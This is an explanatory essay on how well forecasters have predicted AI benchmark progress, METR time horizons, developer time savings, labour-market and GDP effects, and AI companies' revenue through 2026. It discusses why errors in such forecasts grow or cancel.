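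The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, reviewed the results on Planned Obsolescence and reported having been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. So people who followed AI closely did not consistently underestimate its progress in 2025.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the organization that held the 2022 forecasting tournament, regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of its forecasts are for the end of 2026 or later, but AI models have already surpassed some of them.

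One question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a changing set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert forecast that the best model would solve 14 percent of the hardest problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader commented that the four best earlier models had each solved at least one and together had solved three different problems, which makes the advance smaller than the scores suggest.

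Another LEAP question used METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of task that AI models can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an 80 percent chance of success. A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people three hours, which AI models usually finish several times faster.

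The panel answered this question between April 20 and May 11, 2026, when the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's year-end forecast and less than half an hour below the other two.

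Benjamin Todd, a writer who is also on the panel, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He had forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but they reached 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23 percent for the end of 2026, and by his count models had reached 53 percent a year earlier. That figure is higher than GPT-5.2's 33 percent, perhaps because the problem set changes.

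Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both benchmarks, but Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the 40 percent that AI Digest's respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. The two surveys drew on different people, and AI Digest's respondents were unusually confident of fast progress. Their good results in 2025 may therefore reflect who answered more than how predictable benchmarks are.

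Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters also did worse than experts on three benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. The benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent to the scores that models achieved, while experts had given 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent. In 2026, however, superforecasters did slightly better than experts on the time horizon.

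The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 28 years earlier, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. By October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected AI to be much better at answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, than at finding new ideas. This was a sensible objection to relying on benchmarks, but it turned out to be wrong in mathematics.

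### Extending a trend on a log scale

Time horizons have grown by multiplication. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months:

Horizon = starting horizon × 2^(*t*/*d*)

This growth is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same amount. A forecaster can extend the line, but choosing the growth rate is difficult. METR's older estimate was a doubling every 7 months, or slightly more than threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's data, puts the newer pace at a doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

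LEAP's question makes a convenient example. The record was 1.5 hours on April 20, and 8.4 months remained in 2026.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 8.4 months | Projected 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2 | 3.4 hours |
| 3.6 months | 2.3 | 7.6 hours |

The panel's medians, 3 to 3.5 hours, match the slower trend, and Todd's forecast of 6 hours falls between the two trends. Horizons jump when a company releases a new model, so a projection also depends on its starting day. A projection that starts just before a large release will look too low within weeks, as the slower projection did in May.

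Todd attributes many of the low forecasts to uncertainty about which trend would hold. In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace seen since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number about halfway between the slower and faster trends. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so those forecasts were too low.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 had the same problem. At the start of the year, the longest 50 percent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. After 12 months, the slower trend would bring it to about 16 hours and the faster one to about 49 hours. Cotra's median was 24 hours, which implies a doubling about every five months. Cotra writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the forecast already looked clearly too low by early March.

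METR's test could not confirm a figure that high at the time because its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November METR published results from a test set with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months and that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Earlier in 2026, Soto and colleagues had expected models to take years to get that far.

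Forecasting a number between two trends is a reasonable hedge because it limits the worst possible miss, but that number is the least likely result if one of the trends holds. A range shows the uncertainty better. Cotra's ran from 15 hours at the 20th percentile to about 40 hours at the 80th, which covers most of the distance between the trends. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not happened by November 2026.

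LEAP's longer-range answers imply a much sharper slowdown. The median forecast for the 80 percent horizon was 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. That is about 1.2 doublings in three to four years, or roughly one every two and a half to three years. Medians from separate questions need not be exactly consistent, but the difference from a doubling every 7 months is too large to be explained by rounding.

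METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50 percent time horizons, lowering them by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent reduction equals about five weeks of progress at the faster pace, which is small compared with the threefold gap between the two trends after a year.

Percentage scores need a different scale because they can't pass 100. Forecasters often convert them to odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved, and assume that the odds grow by a constant factor in each period. The percentage score then follows an S-shaped logistic curve, rising slowly near 0, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100. Todd admits having missed that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step on this scale as one from 10 to 20, so AI may be improving quickly on a benchmark where its score looks stuck.

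Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2 percent in late 2024 to 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. The odds of a correct answer rose from 0.02 to 0.69, a factor of about 34. Extending that growth in the odds for nine more months, as a straight line on the logistic scale does, gives a score of about 91 percent, close to the actual 94. A straight line through the percentages gives only 70. But a forecaster who started from o3's score of 24 percent, announced within weeks of the 2 percent, would have projected about 55 percent on the logistic scale. The scale helps only after the forecaster has decided which scores belong to the trend, and FrontierMath was so new that there were few to choose from.

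### Predictions of time saved

METR has also tested forecasts of time saved, in a randomized trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI use. The 246 tasks averaged about two hours each. When developers could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI features, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

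Becker and colleagues also described the trial in detail to 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts and asked them to predict the result. They offered most of the experts up to $50 for an accurate prediction, and the rest up to $100.

| Forecaster | Predicted change in completion time | Miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts | −39% | 58 |
| Machine learning experts | −38% | 57 |
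| The developers, before starting | −24% | 43 |
| Baseline: AI makes no difference | 0% | 19 |
| Measured result | +19% | |

Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. All three groups got the direction wrong and did worse than the no-difference baseline. The developers' skill against that baseline was about −4. The result is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer, but the baseline would have been much more accurate even at the low end. After the trial, the developers still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

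The developers were much better at predicting which tasks would take longest than how AI would affect their speed. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

Earlier experiments may have misled the experts. Becker and colleagues cite two, in which AI sped up coding tasks by 56 and 21 percent, and the experts' predictions fall between those figures. In the experiment with the larger gain, programmers wrote a very basic web server, a task that probably appeared many times in the AI models' training data. The developers in METR's trial were working on projects with more than a million lines of code on average, and they had far more knowledge of those projects than any model.

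Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence that five features of the setting contributed to the slowdown, including the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects and the AI's unreliability. They warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a good deal of time.

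METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18 percent for the ten developers who had also been in the earlier trial, and by 4 percent for the 47 new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer for the returning group and from 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer for the new one, so both include zero. The original group's prediction that AI would shorten tasks by 24 percent was badly wrong in early 2025 but falls within the later interval for those who returned. A forecast of time saved can therefore be roughly right about the size of the effect but wrong about when it will occur.

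METR considers this trial's data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip ruled out AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI would save one hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two. AI would save 26 percent overall. If the developer keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of 10 percent. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It had also cut pay to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

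The developers in this trial also recorded their predictions before the coin flip. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used them to test whether developers could tell where AI would help. TFD estimates a speedup of 6 percent across all tasks and 12 percent for tasks that developers had predicted would go substantially faster with AI. The developers therefore seem to have been somewhat able to rank tasks by AI's benefit, even though the average benefit was hard to estimate. The true difference may be larger, because developers kept some of the tasks they expected AI to help with most out of the trial.

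### From benchmark scores to time saved

The machine learning experts in METR's first trial knew the benchmarks well but forecast the result no better than the economists did. METR gives several reasons why a longer time horizon need not save anyone time. Its benchmark tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. The human times come from people new to the material, so a "two-hour task" takes a freelancer two hours but may take someone who knows the project much less. In separate tests, METR found that AI agents' results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

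Becker and colleagues saw a similar gap in the projects from their trial. Agents working alone could often write the core of a requested feature, but they left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such work would pass an automatic check of the core function, but the developer would still have to finish it.

Newer models have not closed the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on tasks that Epoch AI staff do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its combined index of benchmark scores. METR's November update included work that calls for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

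Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show the same divide. In January, Cotra predicted which tasks AI would manage by December, and in August found that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected. Mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, was furthest ahead. Whether AI could organize a child's birthday party remained uncertain, and planning a wedding was still far off. A forecast based on the pace in mathematics would have badly overestimated progress in event planning.

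Benchmark trends give some information about time saved. Between METR's two trials, models improved and the estimate for returning developers moved from a slowdown to a speedup. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison. METR randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, and eight hours to make a script that trains an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Both groups used AI, so this measures the gain from a better model, not the gain over working without AI. The task also resembles a benchmark, since anyone can time the finished script.

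Better models seem likely to save more time, especially on work that is easy to check, but no forecaster has yet shown a reliable way to turn a benchmark score into a percentage of time saved. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to predict both benchmark scores and uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up work. The uplift predictions will be hard to test in an experiment if developers keep refusing to work without AI.

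## What happens to errors when tasks are added up to jobs and whole economies

METR's first trial showed how badly experts can misjudge the time AI saves on a task. An economist estimating AI's effect on a whole economy has to combine thousands of such judgments. The result can be more accurate than any one of them or much less accurate, depending on whether the errors are independent and whether the economist adds or multiplies the numbers.

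### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose a forecaster predicts the percentage change in employment for 100 occupations of equal size. Each forecast is typically off by 10 percentage points for reasons peculiar to that occupation, such as a licensing rule the forecaster didn't know about. All 100 are also off by the same 5 points because the forecaster misjudged how quickly employers in general would adopt AI.

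In the average of the 100 forecasts, the peculiar errors shrink with the square root of the number of occupations, from 10 points to 10/√100, or 1 point. The shared error is still 5 points. To combine the two, a statistician adds their squares and takes the square root:

Typical error in the average = √(5² + 1²) = √26 ≈ 5.1 points

| Occupations in the average | Independent error | Shared error | Combined error |
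|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 25 | 2 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 831 (the number BLS sorted by exposure) | 0.3 | 5 | 5.0 |

Nearly all the reduction in error from combining occupations comes from the first few dozen. After that, only a better estimate of adoption helps. The reduction is smaller when occupations differ greatly in size. If one occupation made up half of the total and the other 99 split the rest equally, the combined error would be 7.1 points, the same as with four equal occupations.

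The shared error cancels when the forecaster compares two occupations, but their independent errors combine to about 14 points. Comparing large groups removes most of both errors, so the forecast gap between the averages of the 50 most exposed and 50 least exposed occupations would typically be off by only 2 points. Real forecasts would be less accurate, because faster adoption would probably affect exposed occupations more than others. The forecaster would then misjudge the size of the gap but could still rank the groups correctly.

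A forecaster's error can be smaller for the total than for single occupations while skill falls, because the baseline's error can shrink even more. Suppose the past trend misses each occupation by 15 points, and these errors are independent. For single occupations, the forecaster's mean squared error is 125 and the baseline's is 225, so skill is 0.44. For the average of all 100 occupations, the forecaster's squared error is 26 but the baseline's is only 2.25, so skill falls to about −11. The comparison would be closer if AI pushed most occupations in one direction, because the trend would then have a large shared error too.

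### Forecasting a total directly

A forecaster can predict a total from its own history instead of adding up forecasts of its parts. Economists have long argued over which approach is better. In 1960 Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches presented calculations suggesting that aggregation is not necessarily bad. Zellner (2009), in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, recalls Robert Solow's comment that this went against one of the profession's "deep-seated prejudices", its belief in disaggregation.

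*Comparisons of aggregate variable forecasts using aggregate and disaggregate models* describes a trade-off between forecasting a total directly and adding up forecasts of its parts. A single model of the total is biased if the parts behave differently from one another, but errors in the detailed data and in the equations for each part make the summed forecast more erratic. Both problems apply to forecasts of AI's effects, because occupations differ greatly in how much of their work AI can do, and economists have little data on how it has affected any one of them.

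The choice between one equation for the total and separate equations for its parts may matter less than argued above. In *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989) extended Grunfeld and Griliches's test to allow for errors that are correlated across parts, like the shared error above. They applied it to employment in forty UK industries and firmly rejected the hypothesis that a single equation loses nothing, but the two approaches predicted the total almost equally well.

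A forecaster can also include data on the parts in a model of the total, as *Combining disaggregate forecasts or combining disaggregate information to forecast an aggregate* proposes. The paper finds that when the economy's behavior shifts at the time of the forecast, every approach loses accuracy, but their relative accuracy doesn't change. If AI causes such a shift, more detailed data alone won't prevent this loss of accuracy.

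### Multiplying four assumptions

Most task-based forecasts of AI's effect on productivity use a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If an activity becomes cheaper, the economy's total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the cost saving multiplied by the activity's share of total spending. For example, if trucking accounts for 2 percent of GDP and its costs fall by 10 percent, TFP rises by 0.2 percent. The rule is an approximation for small changes in an efficient economy, but within those limits a forecaster doesn't need to know how the activities fit together.

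Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of the rule to AI. The formula has four inputs:

TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks that firms find profitable to automate × average labor cost saving × labor's share of costs

MIT Stone Center lists Acemoglu's inputs beside those of Aghion and Bunel.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
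|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

Acemoglu's product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66 percent. With a labor share of 57 percent instead of 53.5 percent, it would be 0.71 percent, the upper limit he gave in 2024.

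The last column uses logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. The logarithm of 3.0 is 1.10 and the logarithm of 10.3 is 2.33, so the exposed share accounts for 1.10/2.33, or 47 percent, of the gap. Four-fifths of the disagreement is about which tasks AI can do and which of those tasks firms will pay to automate. Experiments on time saved, such as METR's, directly inform only the estimate of cost savings, so even perfect experiments would leave most of the gap unresolved.

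Errors grow when a forecaster multiplies uncertain inputs together. If each of four inputs could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and the errors were independent, the product would typically be off by a factor of about 2.3. If all four were too high, or all too low, it would be off by a factor of 5. Aghion and Bunel's inputs are all higher than Acemoglu's, and their forecasts differ tenfold. If differences of the same size had gone in unrelated directions, the gap would typically have been fourfold. An economist who believes AI is very capable will tend to choose higher estimates for the exposed share, the profitable share and the cost saving, so errors in these three inputs are probably correlated.

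Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, also estimated AI's effect without the task formula, by comparing AI with past technological revolutions. This gave 0.8 to 1.3 points of extra productivity growth a year, against 0.68 from the formula. The results from the two methods differ far less than the results from the two sets of inputs, though the same two economists chose both the analogy and the inputs behind the 0.68 figure.

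### The same formula in three scenarios

The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, who work with Anthropic's research institute, start from nearly the same formula, with inputs defined somewhat differently. They use the share of tasks that AI affects, then the share of "instances" that people or firms actually do with AI. One contract review, for example, is an instance of the task of reviewing contracts.

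| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per instance (in logarithms) | 26% (0.30) | 36% (0.45) | 55% (0.80) |
| Labor's share of income before AI | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
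| GDP growth in the year to 2030 (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

For the extreme scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80, or 14.4 percent. The full model gives 13.4 percent, because the formula is an approximation that overshoots when changes are large. Three inputs are each 2.5 to 3 times larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, and these increases multiply to a factor of 20.

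The modest scenario differs from Acemoglu's forecast mainly in timing. Its inputs and total gain are close to his, but the gain arrives over about six years instead of ten.

GDP rises more than TFP in every scenario because automation leads firms to install more machines and computers. How much more depends on how readily investors supply capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 21 percent higher than without AI if capital is scarce and 43 percent higher if investors supply any amount at the usual return. The average wage is 9 percent lower in the first case and 30 percent higher in the second. A large error about the supply of capital can therefore make a forecast wrong about whether wages rise or fall, but not about whether GDP rises.

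How fast wages adjust matters much more for office and professional workers than for total GDP. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust instantly, these workers' wages fall by more than 42 percent and their unemployment rate is 2.6 percent. If wages adjust very slowly, their wages end up 2.8 percent higher, but their unemployment rate reaches 24 percent. GDP is 37 percent higher with instant adjustment and 29 percent higher with very slow adjustment.

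Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of tasks and did 10 percent of the instances of those tasks. With a saving of 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, the formula implies that AI had raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent in total, which is hard to detect in measured productivity since 2023. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so GDP figures published before then can barely distinguish them, but the share of work that people do with AI might distinguish them earlier.

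### Bottlenecks inside a job

Hulten's rule overstates the productivity gain when AI greatly speeds up most of a job. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes nine of them ten times faster. Those nine hours shrink to 54 minutes and the tenth is unchanged, so the job takes 1.9 hours and the worker is about 5.3 times as productive. Hulten's rule gives a factor of 7.9, because it still gives the faster work a weight of 90 percent, although that work now takes only 47 percent of the time. The rule is almost exact for small changes. If AI made the same nine hours of work 10 percent faster, the rule would give a gain of 9.0 percent, and the true gain would be 8.9 percent.

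Suppose AI does nine hours of a ten-hour job ten times faster and can't help with the remaining hour. After a large speedup, the main thing to forecast is that remaining hour. If AI worked 20 times faster instead of ten, the job would take 1.45 hours, a 6.9-fold gain over working without AI. The gain would be the same if AI still worked ten times faster but could also do half of the remaining hour. Benchmarks are more informative about the nine hours than about the last one.

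Tasks are linked by quality as well as speed. Economists call production "O-ring," after the failed seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, when the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the rest. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe. If a worker does each of ten steps at 90 percent quality, the quality of the result is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If a machine does five of the steps perfectly, quality rises to 59 percent. The worker can then spend more time on the other five, and if this raises each of them to 95 percent, quality reaches 77 percent.

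*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that when a job's tasks depend on one another, automating one task changes the value of automating the others. Firms may therefore have to automate several tasks at once, even if the machines improve smoothly. Partial automation can raise workers' income, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores that simply add up tasks will overstate job losses in such jobs. This error has the same sign in every occupation of this kind, so it does not cancel in the total.

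### Where the exposed tasks sit

Two occupations can have the same exposure score and very different prospects. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which displaced operators, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The economists can spend the saved time on research and teaching, but the operators had few other tasks in their job.

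*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on US data from 2010 to 2023. It finds that firms' demand for an occupation falls as the average exposure of its tasks rises, but falls less when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. To isolate AI's effect, the paper uses differences in the universities from which firms had historically hired. The overall effect on employment was modest, because firms that adopted AI became more productive and hired more people. Most of this period was before ChatGPT, so the size of the effect may be different for language models.

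The order of tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI can do the three middle steps in a chain, and the data scientist checks only the finished draft. If the steps that suit AI were scattered between steps that need a person, someone would have to check each of them separately.

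This makes gains lumpy. For example, suppose three consecutive steps each take an hour by hand, a check takes half an hour, the AI's running time is negligible, and the worker reruns the AI after every failure.

| AI's chance of success on each step | By hand | AI, with a check after each step | AI, with one check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 hours | 3.8 hours | 7.8 hours |
| 60% | 3 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours |
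| 90% | 3 hours | 1.7 hours | 0.7 hours |

Raising AI's reliability from zero to 40 percent saves no time, because the worker is still better off working by hand, while raising it from 60 to 90 percent cuts the work by more than two-thirds. A forecaster who correctly extends a smooth trend in reliability can therefore be years off about when a company will benefit. Adding up many companies reduces this error somewhat, since they start to benefit at different times. But most of them use the same few AI models, so many can start to benefit at once after a single new release.

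Demirer and colleagues looked for chains of adjacent steps done by AI. They combined records of how people use Anthropic's Claude with ratings of AI exposure and with business processes whose steps practitioners had listed in order. AI-performed steps were next to each other far more often than chance would produce. At a given level of exposure, AI did a smaller share of the steps when the exposed ones were scattered. No one had recorded the order of tasks for occupations in general, so Demirer and colleagues had a language model generate it. Its orderings substantially matched those in two sets of real processes. The evidence describes who uses AI and for what. It supports adding the order of tasks to exposure scores, but it doesn't show how much this would improve a forecast of jobs.

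### Demand for the finished work

If AI halves the time an accountant needs to prepare a tax return, and competition halves the price, employment depends on how many more returns customers buy. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent fall in price.

| Elasticity of demand | Tax returns sold | Hours of accountants' work |
|---|---|---|
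| 0.5 | 41% more | 29% less |
| 1 | Twice as many | No change |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as many | 41% more |

A forecaster who assumes an elasticity of 0.5 when it is actually 1.5 gets the direction of the effect wrong. Korinek and colleagues use a related elasticity of 0.5 in their model, so when AI helps workers with a task, about half of the saving goes into doing more of it. Other occupations absorb many of the people who leave office work. In the substantial scenario, employment in office and professional occupations falls 3.9 percent from mid-2026, employment elsewhere rises 4.6 percent, and unemployment is less than a percentage point above normal. Someone who misjudged which occupations would shrink could still forecast total employment well.

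Radiology is a common example of a job forecast that failed although its author was largely right about the technology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the field now has a shortage, even though regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products. Besides reading scans, radiologists check patient histories, judge urgency and sign reports. Cheaper scans may not have created the extra demand, since an aging population needs more scans anyway.

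### How much the answer depends on weak links

For the economy as a whole, the bottleneck question is how easily people can substitute one kind of work for another. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution across tasks. At 0 the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, like the ten-hour job above. At 1, spending on each task stays a constant share of the total however cheap it becomes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much GDP would rise if machines did some tasks infinitely well:

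New GDP / old GDP = (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is the share of GDP that the tasks account for and *σ* is the elasticity.

| Tasks automated with infinite productivity | *σ* = 0.25 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.7% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all paid work, a third of GDP | +14% | +50% | +238% |

Automating software alone would raise GDP by only a small amount at every elasticity, so a forecaster can be confident that it would not transform GDP. The estimated gains from automating a third of the economy differ by a factor of 17 depending on the elasticity, and at an elasticity of exactly 1 the gain would be infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which gives a gain of a little under 20 percent. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they note that published estimates range from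 below 1 to above it.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, with automation speeding up the research that leads to more automation. No statistical agency records how fast automation has proceeded since 1950, so they estimated it by asking ChatGPT to list an industry's essential tasks and judge what share of each task machines did in past years, a step they call "heroic". From this they calculate that across US private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

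If that pace continues, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points faster than people, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes in the simulation then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Part of the difference arises because the fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, well above the actual rate.

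The estimate behind the slower path depends heavily on how accurately ChatGPT identified automated tasks. If the automation rate from ChatGPT were twice the true one, the 3.6-point gap could be as small as 0.1 points. Errors on individual tasks would tend to cancel out when the tasks are added up, but a general tendency to label too many tasks as automated would not.

Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines eventually do every task, do almost every task, or never do the last few percent. Under the slower calibration, growth eventually explodes in one case and falls to about 0.5 percent a year in another. But the paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from this century's GDP data which assumption is right.

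The results have also changed between versions of the paper, which Jones and Tonetti label preliminary. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an earlier version in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040. Coey attributes much of the dispute over AI and growth to the weak-links assumption. In the version discussed in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), the fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore growth of at least 30 percent by then. Past data can't settle that disagreement, because machines have not yet taken over every task in any industry that Jones and Tonetti studied.

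## Forecasts of AI companies' revenue and investment

Among economic forecasts about AI, those about the AI industry itself can be checked soonest. Forecasters have published many predictions, for specific dates, of AI developers' revenue and of spending on chips and data centers, and the outcomes are often known within months. Most of the revenue forecasts are of annualized revenue, also called the run rate, which scales a company's recent sales to a full year. For example, a company that sold $2 billion of services last month has annualized revenue of $24 billion.

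### Revenue grew faster than forecasters expected

In its survey for 2025, AI Digest asked respondents to forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found two main reasons the forecast was too low. AI Digest had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true total was about $6.4 billion by December 2024. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

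The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure that respondents saw. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given about $22 billion, closing two-fifths of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The rest of the gap came from respondents expecting too little growth.

Extrapolating from 2024's growth would also have underestimated revenue. You and Bye (2026) calculate in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024. Repeating that growth from $6.4 billion gives about $20 billion for the end of 2025, which is closer to the actual figure than the survey's median but still a third too low.

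Extrapolation failed because revenue growth sped up, to 4.7-fold in 2025 and to a pace of 7.5-fold a year in the first eight months of 2026. Forecasters had good reason to expect growth to slow, since technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely more than double it in a year. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. ChatGPT had a similar effect earlier, when OpenAI went from about $28 million in revenue in 2022 to $1 billion in annualized revenue in 2023. Its growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Forecasters can't tell from past revenue when the next such jump will come.

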